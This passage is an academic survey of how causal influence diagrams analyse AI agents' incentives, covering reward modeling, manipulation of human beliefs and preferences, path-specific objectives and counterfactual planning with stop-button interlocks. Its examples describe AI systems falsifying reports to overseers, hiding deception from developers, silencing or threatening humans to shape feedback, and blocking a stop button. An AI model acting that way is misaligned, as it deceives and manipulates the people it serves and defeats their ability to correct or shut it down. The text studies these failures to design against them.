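Constrained optimization meets the conditions by definition, provided some policy can meet them all. But vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility. If designers could calculate that, they could build a system to maximize it and would need instructions much less. Carey and Everitt therefore treat the conditions as targets for approximate methods. AI advisers could debate a plan in front of the human to help her stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could encourage caution.

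### A comparison without diagrams

The researcher Evan Hubinger compared proposals without causal influence diagrams in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. He asks four questions about each proposal:

1. Would we like a system that really pursued its training objective? (outer alignment)
2. Does training produce a system that pursues that objective? (inner alignment)
3. Could developers use the method without losing their lead over competitors? (training competitiveness)
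4. Would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI to do? (performance competitiveness)

The diagrams mainly help with the first question, and the two methods agree about approval. Hubinger imagines iterated amplification with unlimited training. If each system imitates a person who consults the previous system, the result behaves like a huge tree of people consulting one another. If each system instead seeks that person's approval, the tree also contains systems that may have learned to win approval with bad ideas. He therefore finds it harder to guarantee that the approval version is safe. In a causal influence diagram, this problem appears as the path answer → person's judgment → score.

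Hubinger adds that approval could lead to the same tree of people if the person rated each answer by its distance from what she would have done before seeing it. The diagram shows that this repair still has a weakness, because the answer can affect how she judges the distance even though it can't change her earlier choice. Having a program measure the distance would remove that path.

The diagrams also distinguish cases that the overview groups together. For reward modeling, Hubinger names the chance of tricking the user as one of several influences on outer alignment and finds the overall result very hard to determine. The diagrams show that the agent's incentives depend on whether designers freeze the reward model, update it while the agent works, or use new feedback only for later agents. Designers can see from the diagrams which arrangement gives the agent a reason to influence its feedback,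 though not whether the learned reward is right.

Hubinger's second question exposes an assumption in the diagrams, that the system's goal is its training score. A trained system might score well while pursuing a different goal and hide this from its developers. Hubinger also considers what a system knows. In his "STEM AI" proposal, developers train a system only on science, engineering and mathematics and inspect its internal workings to check that it isn't thinking about anything else. A system without a detailed model of people should be worse at tricking them. A diagram that shows only the system's answers, their effects and its score would look the same whether or not the system had such a model.

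The last two questions rule out designs that are safe only because they do very little, and they show differences in what the proposals could achieve. Debate can in theory solve a larger class of problems than researchers have shown approval-based amplification or recursive reward modeling can solve, if the debaters are arbitrarily strong and can cross-examine earlier versions of each other in front of the judge. Hubinger cautions that the practical difference might be very small, because no real system is arbitrarily strong.

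The two methods can also lead to different recommendations. Suppose an overseer inspects a system for signs of deception. Penalizing the system for a bad result would add a path through the overseer's judgment, so an analyst might prefer to keep inspections out of the score. Hubinger points out that a system inspected only occasionally may become deceptive between inspections and then hide it. Penalties throughout training might stop deception from developing, though he warns that they might instead produce systems that pass inspection without being safe. The choice depends on how well the overseer can detect deception and how training changes the system, which the diagram's arrows don't show.

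## What changes when the human's beliefs can be influenced

In most of the diagrams so far, what people want is fixed, but real people change their minds, sometimes because of what a machine tells them.

The node $\Theta^H_i$ represents what the human wants at step $i$, given her beliefs at the time. Arrows lead to $\Theta^H_{i+1}$ from $\Theta^H_i$, the state of the world and the agent's action. The state matters because events can also change beliefs, as when someone sees through an open door what is in the next room. If the agent learns its reward function from people, another arrow leads from what they want to that function. An analyst could represent all this with the existing arrow from action to reward function, but a separate node distinguishes an agent that edits a file from one that lies to its users.

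### A company and its shareholders

Suppose an AI runs a company according to its shareholders' wishes, and the shareholders currently care only about profit. If they learn that the company contributes to global warming, they will accept less profit in return for lower emissions, and a sound learning process would change the AI's reward function to match. But the AI also writes the report on emissions, so it can influence whether the shareholders learn this and whether its reward function changes.

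In this invented example, an AI reports to a factory's shareholders, then runs the factory either at full output or cleanly. An honest report changes the shareholders' minds. A falsified one leaves their wishes unchanged, and producing it subtracts 1 point. Shareholders who care only about profit value full output at 10 and clean production at 6. Those who know about the emissions value them at 2 and 8.

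| Design | Wishes that score the factory | Predicted score, honest report | Predicted score, falsified report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward function, TI-considering | those at the start | 6 | 9 |
| Current reward function, TI-ignoring | those at the start | 10 | 9 |
| Direct learning, including CIRL | those the shareholders have by then | 8 | 9 |
| Counterfactual reward function | those they would have after reading audited figures | 8 | 7 |

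The TI-considering agent foresees that an honest report will change its reward function and that it will then run the factory cleanly, which scores only 6 under its current reward function. It therefore gains by keeping shareholders' beliefs as they are. The causal path is report → shareholders' beliefs → next reward function → later action → later state → score. The same incentive could lead it to argue that global warming isn't real. The TI-ignoring agent plans for full output whatever it reports, so lying would lose it a point and gain it nothing.

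The new arrow removes the protection that fixed preferences gave CIRL, so direct learning has a shorter path: report → shareholders' beliefs → score. A direct learner falsifies the report because shareholders who know less are easier to satisfy, not because it wants to preserve its goal.

This conclusion depends on what the preference node contains. If the node held the shareholders' underlying values, including a dislike of warming that they haven't yet connected with their own company, the machine would gain nothing from a false report. But it would then have to infer wishes that people express only once they know the facts.

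A counterfactual reward function prevents the agent from increasing its reward by manipulating people's beliefs. For example, if the safe policy is to publish audited figures, the agent scores its plans by what shareholders would have wanted after reading those figures, which a false report can't change. However, the agent now needs a model of how beliefs change. Recommender companies have records of how their users' tastes have shifted, but similar records are unlikely to exist for many other beliefs, and collecting them might require manipulating people in the ways the design should prevent. The designers also need a safe policy for talking to people. If they knew exactly which questions to ask and which facts to present, they could find out much of what people want themselves, without an agent that learns through conversation. Training a new agent on each round of feedback also keeps an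 agent's influence on people from affecting its own reward, but it rules out designs like CIRL, in which people and the machine respond to each other during a task.

### Leaving some effects out of the score

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a general way to remove an incentive of this kind. It divides the state of the world into a robust part, $S$, and a delicate part, $Z$. A variable is delicate if a reward for it is hard to specify and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political opinions are an example, since it may be unethical to specify which opinions a recommender should produce. A share price may be delicate because deliberately moving it could be illegal.

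The agent then maximizes a path-specific objective, which counts the effects of an action along some causal paths and leaves out the rest. Let $a$ be the action, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy that the agent expects to follow afterward, and $Z_{\bar a}$ the values that the delicate variables would have taken after the default action. The agent scores $a$ by

$$U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

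The method scores the agent by the utility that would result if its action had its usual effects on the robust state, while the delicate state developed as it would have after the default action. In the diagram, the method deletes the arrows from the agent's actions and from the robust state into later delicate variables. If the arrows from the robust state remained, the agent could still gain by changing people's surroundings in order to change their opinions. The arrows out of the delicate variables stay, so the agent still takes people's opinions into account. But no path leads from its action through those opinions to the score, so by the path test it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

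Designers can choose the imagined values of $Z$ in three ways:

- **Policy baseline:** simulate how the delicate variables would develop if the agent followed some trusted policy.
- **State baseline:** apply a rule for how these variables usually develop.
- **Fixed state:** hold them at their present values.

Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as approximations for cases where designers can't simulate the whole system. Whichever baseline designers choose, it must not depend, even indirectly, on the action the agent is evaluating. If they use the values that the agent's actions really produce, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

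The score is also hard to estimate. Designers can't estimate it from experiments alone over more than one step, because nobody can observe what would happen if an action changed a person's surroundings but not her opinions. They need a simulator or further assumptions about how the variables are related.

In a toy example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short one. The agent can push the person into a river, which carries no reward or penalty. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. If the person's position is the delicate variable and the baseline is a fixed state, the short path is worth nothing, because the score is calculated as if the person were still standing there. The agent then takes the long path and earns 1.

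If the person is already in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average return to 1.43. They consider this responsiveness desirable in many cases. A drawback is that an agent that gets no credit for its effects on a delicate variable has no reason to repair damage to it.

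Several earlier proposals are special cases. In current-reward-function optimization, the reward function is the delicate variable and the baseline is its present value. Counterfactual reward functions and decoupled approval both use a policy baseline. In decoupled approval, the baseline policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time.

### Why the variable has to be stable

Removing an incentive makes people safer only if the agent is unlikely to harm them without one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require delicate variables to be stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to affect them badly. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press in the right places but stays shut if you fumble with it or even use it as a hammer.

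Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment used the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study of hidden incentives. In the simulation, users grow more interested in the topics they see and more loyal if they like the recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders to copy, so that it no longer rewarded changes in users' interests.

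All three baselines slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and little effect on loyalty. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed people's interests somewhat, and an accurate one changed them faster because it kept showing people the same topics. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, at first seemed to reduce the drift, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

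A single harmful example can show that a variable is unstable, but no experiment can prove it stable under all ordinary behavior. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political opinions may be fairly stable, since people already hear competing messages from many directions. But they add that if the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalize him, a recommender can radicalize him even when its only objective is to interest him.

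The method is harder to apply to the company. If the designers hold the shareholders' beliefs at their present values, the AI has no reason to falsify the emissions report, but it also has no reason to write an honest one. Splitting the state into delicate and robust variables doesn't help, because the honest report and the false one act on the same belief, and the designers would have to separate these two kinds of influence. One speculative option is to have another model summarize how a message is meant to change people's beliefs, so that they can reject the message before reading it. This assumes that the summary is less persuasive than the message.

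### Which of a person's preferences should count

When preferences change, a designer also has to decide which ones the system should serve. For example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that and order a burger. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study such cases with a Markov decision process in which the human's reward function, $R_\theta$, can change at every step. The parameter $\theta$ covers anything that affects how the human judges events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

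They measure influence against an "inaction policy," $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system does nothing. Let $\xi^\theta$ be the sequence of reward functions that the person has over time. An objective creates an incentive for reward influence if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ gives

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi^*)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

This definition is broader than an instrumental control incentive because it also covers changes that are only side effects.

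The main example is a recommender that can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first such recommendation is worth −100 to him and each later one +100. A system that scores each recommendation by Bob's preferences at the time, then adds up the scores, therefore gains by converting him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, because Bob's original preferences favor never showing him this material and his altered ones favor always showing it.

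Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives.

| Objective | Whose judgment scores each step | Effect on the person |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the person's at that step | often rewards influence, as with Bob |
| Final reward | the person's at the end | rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
| Initial reward | the person's at the start | can lock in early preferences, and can still reward influence |
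| Natural shifts | what the person's would have been without the system | can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | the person's at that step | no influence allowed, so doing nothing is often the only optimal policy |
| Myopic reward | the person's at that step, with no later steps counted | can reward influence that pays off immediately |
| Privileged reward | a standard that the designers consider correct | can still reward influence, even away from that standard |
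| ParetoUD | every judgment that the person could come to have | influence only if no possible judgment rates it worse than inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble those used in practice. A recommender trained on clicks collects reactions as they happen, so its objective is close to real-time reward. Developers usually train language models on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to final reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this training may help explain flattery and deception in such models, since an answer can earn approval by changing the reader's mind before she judges it.

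The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. It first discards every policy that at least one reachable version of the person would rate below inaction. From the rest, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without being made worse for another. For Bob, the first step leaves only inaction.

The TI-ignoring form of current-reward-function optimization falls under initial reward, and path-specific objectives fall under natural shifts. Both pass the path test, but both can reward influence. An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how this can happen. Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He won't pursue it by himself, but his AI assistant could push him to. Once he is a poet, he hates it. An assistant that scores his whole life by his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps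 him one, which loses 10 points per step by his later preferences. The assistant gains nothing from the change in his preferences, which is a side effect of making him a poet. The path test ignores this side effect, but Carroll and colleagues' definition counts it as influence.

Initial preferences can also be bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the designers learn his reward function, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories. If he somehow recovers, it converts him again. Asking Bob about his preferences from time to time might not help, because he would request more conspiracy theories.

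Designers also cannot remove influence just by changing how far ahead a system plans. A longer horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and gives the system more time to benefit from them. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences, influence is optimal over a long enough horizon if it allows a higher long-run average reward. But a longer horizon can also reveal drawbacks. A recommender that considers only the next click chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can account for users losing trust in it. Even the one-step agent in *MONA* keeps a control incentive on the state its action directly produces. If that state includes the user's mood or beliefs, the agent can still gain by changing them.

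Carroll and colleagues find that every objective on the list either permits undesirable influence or is so cautious that the system is often useless. They doubt that a better formula would solve this, because the same numbers can represent a good change or a bad one. If the recommendations were violin lessons that Bob hates until he learns to play, many people would want the system to persist. Their examples are deliberately small and prove only that each objective can fail. The comparison also assumes that designers know how people's preferences change, which makes their task easier than it would be in practice, so missing data can't explain the failures. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

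### Several people, each with their own AI

In the examples so far, the machine influences the person whose preferences it serves. It may also gain by influencing a person whose preferences another machine serves, as Francis Rhys Ward describes in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*.

In one example, two people each have an AI that makes vaccines during a pandemic, and they disagree about how much to make of each of two types. Each AI learns its own human's preference from what that human says. The first AI can poison the second human so that she gives no feedback. This changes what the second AI learns, which changes the vaccines it makes and, in turn, the first pair's reward.

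Ward's proposed remedy, the shared value prior, is to build each AI to assume that all humans want similar things. The first AI then has a reason to listen to the second human, because what she says is evidence about what its own human wants. In an invented version, each AI makes one batch of vaccine, and the first human gains 1 for every batch of the type she prefers, whichever AI makes it. Her AI believes that she probably wants type 1. The second AI makes the type its human asks for, or type 1 if she says nothing.

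| What the first AI assumes about the second human | Its confidence that its own human wants type 1 | Expected score if it silences her | Expected score if it lets her speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| her preference is unrelated, with even odds | 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 90% likely to want the same as its own human | 70% | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% likely to want the same as its own human | 95% | 1.9 | 1.85 |

In the second row, the first AI follows what she says because her view is better evidence than its own guess. In the third, it already knows enough to ignore her, so she can only make the second AI choose the wrong type. A reader of the post objected that the remedy is therefore temporary, and that designers should be wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward had already listed both problems, and replied that he wasn't sure he endorsed the remedy. He suggested that an AI might stay uncertain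 for longer if the humans were unsure of their preferences or if those preferences changed. Another reader pointed out that with many humans, an AI could listen to as many as it needs and silence the rest.

The remedy may also encourage other abuses. An AI could treat the second human as an "information pump" and interrogate her, or threaten her and learn from whether she gives in.

Readers also disputed what Ward counts as manipulation. He defines it as influencing another person's action in a way that leaves her worse off, and cooperation as the opposite. This is narrower than counting any effect on a person's mind, which would include every conversation. But a critic replied that almost anything said to a group lowers somebody's expected utility, so nearly all communication with groups would still qualify. The critic mentioned instead training a system on human judgments of what is manipulative,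 which would mean giving up on a formal definition based on causal diagrams.

Those judgments would have to come from people who haven't been manipulated. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and doesn't care which kinds of people behave in which way, the person's behavior carries no information about her preferences. Her behavior is just as uninformative to an observer who can't rule out such manipulation, even if it never takes place.

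## How the conclusions depend on the choice of variables and arrows

In the previous section, adding an arrow from the machine's actions to people's preferences removed the protection that fixed preferences gave CIRL, even though the machine's design stayed the same. Anyone who uses a causal influence diagram to judge a real system therefore has to justify the diagram's nodes and arrows, and it may not be possible to tell which diagram is right from records of the system's behavior.

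### Two graphs for the same data

An appendix to Carey's thesis contains a very small example. A decision *D* is 0 or 1, a variable *W* copies it, and utility *U* always comes out as twice *D*. Two graphs fit these facts:

| | Graph with an arrow from *W* to *U* | Graph without that arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for *W* | *W* = *D* | *W* = *D* |
| Rule for *U* | *U* = *W* + *D* | *U* = 2*D* |
| Utility when *D* = 1 | 2 | 2 |
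| Utility when *D* = 1 but someone sets *W* to 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Instrumental control incentive on *W*? | yes | no |

For example, let *D* = 1 mean that a recommender shows a user political posts, *W* = 1 mean that the user gets angry, and *U* be the number of clicks. Users who see political posts always get angry and click twice, while the others stay calm and never click. If the graph has an arrow from *W* to *U*, anger causes one of the two clicks, and if it doesn't, the posts cause both directly and anger has no effect on clicks. The company's records look the same in either case, however long it collects them and whatever mixture of posts it tries. To tell the graphs apart, someone has to change a user's mood without changing her posts, such as by calming her down after she has seen political ones, and then count the clicks.

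Both graphs are causal in an older, weaker sense used in decision analysis, because both correctly show that the decision affects *W* and *U*. Carey's example shows that analyzing incentives requires the stronger sense, in which every arrow describes what would happen if someone intervened.

The direction of an arrow matters for response incentives too. Suppose an admissions program reads applicants' test scores, which correlate closely with the schools they attended. If good schools raise scores, the graph contains the path school → score → admission and admits a response incentive on the school. If schools instead select pupils by score, the arrow runs from score to school, and moving an applicant to another school would leave her score and the program's decision unchanged. The correlation is the same in both cases, but a regulator worried about discrimination between schools would reach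 opposite conclusions.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give two requirements for an accurate diagram. A directed path should lead from one node to another if and only if changing the first from outside could affect the second. The diagram must also allow for the correlations in the data, including those that remain once some other variables are known. These requirements exclude many diagrams but leave the analyst several choices.

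### Merging, splitting and leaving out nodes

One choice is how much to include in a single node. The basic diagram for reinforcement learning has one node for the state of the world at each step, while the diagram for reward tampering has separate nodes for the state and the reward function. The basic diagram can still be correct when an agent can tamper with its reward, because the computer that calculates the reward is part of the world and the state can include it. But honest work and tampering then follow the same path, action → state → reward. The graph admits an incentive to influence the state, which the designers want, but doesn't show that the state includes the reward function.

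Merging variables can also suggest an incentive that doesn't exist. Suppose a recommender's posts affect a user's opinions but not her internet speed, and her clicks depend on her internet speed but not her opinions. A single "user" node would have an arrow from the posts and an arrow to the clicks, so it would meet the path test even though neither of its parts does. If the merged node keeps all the arrows of its parts, merging can't hide an incentive, because any path through a part is also a path through the merged node. Such a diagram can therefore rule out incentives, but it can't show which part of a merged node an incentive concerns.

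Some nodes can't be merged, because a causal influence diagram may not contain loops. In the recommender's diagram, combining the user's original and influenced opinions would create the loop opinions → model of opinions → posts → opinions.

An analyst can also leave variables out. The diagram for reward modeling has no node for the reward model, and its arrows run straight from feedback to reward. Because the path test gives results only for nodes in the graph, the diagram can't show whether the agent would gain by editing the file that contains the reward model. Leaving the node out doesn't change what the diagram predicts about the remaining nodes, since a single arrow can stand for a node that only passes an influence on.

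The user's preferences, by contrast, must stay in that diagram. They influence the feedback at every step, so a user who praises diamonds on Monday will probably praise them on Tuesday. Without the preferences, the diagram would wrongly imply that Monday's praise doesn't help predict Tuesday's once we know the agent's actions and the state of the world. An arrow from Monday's feedback to Tuesday's would restore the correlation, but it would also imply that falsifying Monday's feedback changes what the user says on Tuesday.

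A fixed graph also assumes that each variable exists whatever the agent does. If a recommender can drive a user away, the user's answer to next week's survey exists only in some outcomes. Carey suggests that a tree of possible events may describe such cases better, and that researchers could try to develop similar tests for trees.

### Drawing the agent

The analyst must decide which parts of a system to treat as agents. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues treated the assistants in recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification as implementation details and left them out. Carey describes a case, which he credits to Paul Christiano, where this kind of choice changes the result.

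A hypothetical recommender uses Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action. It has learned that a provocative post leads to eight clicks and a calm one to five. If we model the whole recommender as the agent and clicks as its utility, the diagram contains the path post → user's mood → clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's mood.

An analyst could instead draw only the part of the program that looks up the two estimates and picks the larger. This smaller agent's utility is the estimate, 8 or 5, and nothing that later happens to the user can change it. The user's mood no longer lies on a path to utility, so the incentive disappears and her anger counts as a side effect. Both diagrams describe the same program, which provokes the same users. According to Carey, adding the estimating part as another agent whose goal is accurate estimates doesn't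 change which variables meet the test.

A reader of the 2019 comparison objected online that what happens inside the nodes usually matters more than how arrows connect them. The reader added that researchers can break up different proposals in different ways, so comparing the diagrams for CIRL and iterated amplification, for example, might mean comparing unlike things. The authors replied that the proposals themselves are already unlike. They described CIRL as saying, roughly, that the machine somehow infers preferences from what people do, whereas amplification comes with a fairly detailed training criterion. In their view, drawing the diagrams makes this difference easier to notice.

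This explains why the diagrams differ, but it also means that some contrasts between them have little to do with safety. For example, the CIRL diagram has the human's actions between the machine's action and the reward, while the amplification diagram has no human variable between the answer and the score within one round. This is because the amplification diagram covers a round of training, in which nobody acts on the new system's answer, while the CIRL diagram covers a machine at work beside a person. A diagram of amplification in use would also need people who read the answers and act on them, and a diagram of how developers train a CIRL machine would need something in place of the reward, which the machine never sees.

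### A combination of values that never occurs

Even with correct arrows, a repair can depend on a distinction that the data don't contain. The first section's repair for the recommender rewards it for the clicks a user would have made if its posts had not changed her opinions. An online critique applies this repair to a mobile game whose software chooses each new player's first opponent and tries to maximize what the player spends. A manipulative program can match a new player with a much better one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the weapon, and buys one.

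In the diagram, the opponent affects the player's ranking of the weapons, *R*, and the ranking affects her purchases. The repaired program predicts her purchases as if she still had her original ranking, $R_0$. But the match also affects *K*, her knowledge of how to play, and the repair doesn't change that effect.

The repair works in the first version of the game. The player can buy a longsword or a flashy sword that costs more but is no better, and she knows this at first. She learns that swords are useful from an opponent with either weapon, so *K* is the same after both matches. Her ranking changes only if she faces the flashy sword. With her original ranking restored, the program predicts that she will buy the cheaper longsword after either match, so it has no incentive to choose or avoid the opponent with the flashy sword.

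In the second version, the flashy weapon is a mace. Players use maces and swords differently, so a match against a mace also teaches her how to use one. The program must predict what a player would buy if she had learned to use a mace but kept her original ranking, and none of the many players in its data fits that description. The table shows two ways to make this prediction, using invented prices of $2 for the longsword and $10 for the mace.

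| Opponent's weapon | What the player learns to use | Her ranking | Prediction based on ranking | Prediction based on knowledge | Does the program ever see this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | sword | original | $2 | $2 | yes |
| mace | mace | changed | $10 | $10 | yes |
| mace | mace | original | $2 | $10 | no |

Both methods fit every purchase in the program's data. If the program predicts from rankings, the repair works, because both opponents have a score of $2. If it predicts from knowledge, the mace still has a score of $10, because knowledge substitutes for the ranking that the designers removed, and the program keeps matching beginners with players who carry maces.

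Real data would probably include a few players who learn about the mace without changing their ranking, but they may be unusual. One might be an artist who never notices which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. The program would then choose everyone's opponents based on people like this artist. According to the critique, learned predictors are also likely to favor the old manipulative choices, because the knowledge players gain from those choices has always coincided with high spending.

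The path test is correct here. The repaired diagram has no path through the ranking, but it still has the path opponent → knowledge → predicted purchases, and the program uses that path. An analyst who left knowledge out of the diagram would see only a direct arrow from opponent to predicted purchases and might think it harmless.

The designers could treat knowledge the same way as the ranking, but other routes would remain. For example, an opponent might win and take everything the player owns, forcing her to buy replacements. A reader of the critique pointed out that removing these routes one by one makes the program steadily worse at raising sales, and that choosing opponents at random would be simpler. Instead, the critique suggests basing the counterfactual on a random future event, which is unrelated to anything the program does now. The erasure in a counterfactual oracle is such an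 event, and the oracle can learn from it because it sometimes really happens.

### Side effects and the incentive to have an impact

The researchers who developed the incentive theory agreed that a repaired system may still change a variable as a side effect, especially if the variable is correlated with utility. They renamed the "control incentive" the "instrumental control incentive" to stress the difference. The critics answered that correlation is more dangerous than this suggests, because a system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. A program that predicts from knowledge matches beginners with mace carriers, just as a program with an incentive to change their rankings would.

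Carey's impact incentive covers deliberate influence and side effects alike. It compares the value of *W* under a policy π with its value under a baseline policy π′, such as showing only posts that leave opinions alone. There is an impact incentive on *W* if every optimal policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi},W^{\pi'})\big]>c,$$

where δ measures the distance between the two values and *c* is a threshold that the analyst chooses. A graph admits an impact incentive if directed paths lead from the decision to *W* and from the decision to utility. They needn't be the same path. In the example with *U* = 2*D*, *W* therefore passes this test, although it fails the test for an instrumental control incentive.

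Designers can limit side effects with an impact measure, which is a penalty for moving a variable away from its baseline. Suppose provocative posts get ten clicks and shift a user's opinions by four points, while mild posts get nine clicks and shift them by one. With a penalty of half a click per point, provocative posts score 8 and mild ones 8.5, so the recommender shows the mild ones. But the penalty adds the path posts → opinions → penalty → score. This gives the recommender an instrumental control incentive on opinions, even if it had none before, because keeping them close to the baseline raises its score. An analyst who treated every such incentive as a fault would reject a design whose purpose is to protect people's opinions.

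If the worry is deliberate manipulation, Carey recommends path-specific objectives, which exclude from the score any effect that passes through users' opinions. Users can still discover new interests under these objectives. An impact measure is more suitable if opinions should stay near a baseline regardless of what changes them. For example, if political activists post material that draws users toward extremism, a recommender with an impact measure has an incentive to suppress it. Both methods may require an estimate of what a user would have thought in other circumstances. Designers can avoid this in an impact measure by comparing the overall distribution of opinions under the recommender's policy and the baseline policy, which experiments can measure.

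### Whether an incentive exists and how strong it is

The path test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is, and that strength can decide what a system does. In the first section's example, influencing users' opinions gained the recommender four clicks. If angering users also drives some of them away and loses half a click on average, that recommender still gains by angering them, but one that gets only a hundredth of a click from the influence doesn't. Both recommenders' diagrams have the same arrows, so a designer also needs the sizes of the effects to predict what a system will do.

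These numbers can be hard to get, because the incentive formula compares a person with herself under a choice that nobody made. Carey illustrates the general problem with a lawn sprinkler, and it also arises for the recommender. Imagine an experiment in which 90% of users who see political posts get angry, compared with 10% of those who see apolitical ones. Two accounts of individual users fit this result:

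| What makes a user angry | Share of users, account A | Share of users, account B |
|---|---|---|
| only political posts | 90% | 80% |
| only apolitical posts | 10% | none |
| either kind | none | 10% |
| neither kind | none | 10% |

Experiments can't distinguish between these accounts, because no experiment can show the same user both kinds of post at the same moment. To calculate the average strength of an incentive, an analyst has to make a further assumption that experiments can't fully test, for example that the hidden traits that make users prone to anger are unrelated to those that make them click. The path test can show that an incentive is absent without such an assumption, which is one advantage of asking only a yes-or-no question.

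Carey considers the graphical tests most useful when experts know which variables affect which, but not how strongly. This is common in AI design, since designers choose the objective and often the information the system receives. Experts who know less can't draw the graph. Those with plenty of experimental data might not need the tests, because they could measure harm or unfairness directly.

He also advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and look for uses later. If the problem is to get a system to explain its decisions, a response incentive can help identify what influences those decisions, but it can't show how much each influence matters or whether the system can explain itself.

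### One diagram for planning and another for the world

A diagram of a repaired system can mix up what the system assumes when it plans with what happens when it acts. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman draws these separately. A "learning world" diagram shows the agent acting in its real surroundings and recording what it observes, which it uses to learn to predict the effects of its actions. A "planning world" diagram shows the model in which the agent uses these predictions to find the best policy. The agent then carries out the chosen action in the real world. Designers using counterfactual planning deliberately make the planning world differ from the real one.

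An example from the online discussion of the game shows the effect. A recommender can suggest five posts in a row, but the user leaves the site as soon as she declines one. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a panda post. But if she clicks on a panda post, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every later panda post. The planning world leaves out this change in her preferences.

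| Posts | Expected clicks in the planning world | Expected clicks in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| five about cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| five about pandas | 0.66 | 2.00 |

Pandas would bring in twice as many clicks, but the recommender shows cats because it doesn't plan for the change in the user's opinions. The real-world diagram still has an arrow from posts to opinions, so if every available post changed people's opinions, the recommender would change them whichever post it chose.

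The recommender also requires information about the user's original opinions. A real company would have to estimate them from past clicks, many of which came after earlier recommendations had influenced her. It could learn from users who have each seen only one post, but it would then have much less data. The "original opinions" node may be impossible to measure well in practice.

Holtman uses the same method to design an agent with three safety interlocks. The agent stops if someone presses a stop button, if it has run for a set time, or if the reward it expects exceeds a limit. The last condition is meant to catch sudden growth in the agent's power. All three interlocks exist in the real world but not in the planning world. The agent therefore plans as if it would keep working after someone presses the button, so it has no direct incentive to prevent the press.

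The agent may still have an indirect incentive to interfere with its stop button. Suppose it is meant to make paperclips and its planning world includes realistic people. It might find that threatening them would produce more paperclips, and that the threats would work better if it first blocked access to the button. People in the planning world would try to reach the button even though pressing it does nothing there. The designers removed one path from the button to reward, but this plan uses another, through human behavior. Holtman therefore advises overseers to watch for such a move and press the real button first. The limit on expected reward may also stop the agent before it carries out the plan, if the plan looks successful enough. The interlocks can also fail in other ways, for instance if the agent's predictions are wrong or if an action it tries at random damages them.

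Being able to draw a utility node for a system doesn't show that the system pursues that utility. Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which maximizes the reward function, from the agent in the real world, which only does what the resulting plan prescribes. Holtman uses this distinction to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would remove its interlocks because they limit the reward it can collect. An analyst could describe the real-world agent as maximizing a different reward, which is 1 whenever it follows its policy and 0 otherwise, but as Holtman points out, an analyst can make any behavior look rational in this way.

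### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a way to find out by experiment where decision and utility nodes belong. Roughly, it defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A company that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set them differently if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

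Their main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability and on the left otherwise. The first row below describes this situation, and the others show what happens if someone moves the cheese or changes the ice.

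| Chance of moving in the chosen direction | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | left |

A mouse that learns of these changes will switch sides. Kenton and colleagues record this by giving each variable a second node, which contains the rule for how that variable depends on its parents. Arrows from the rules for the ice and the cheese to the mouse's rule show that the mouse would change its behavior if the consequences changed.

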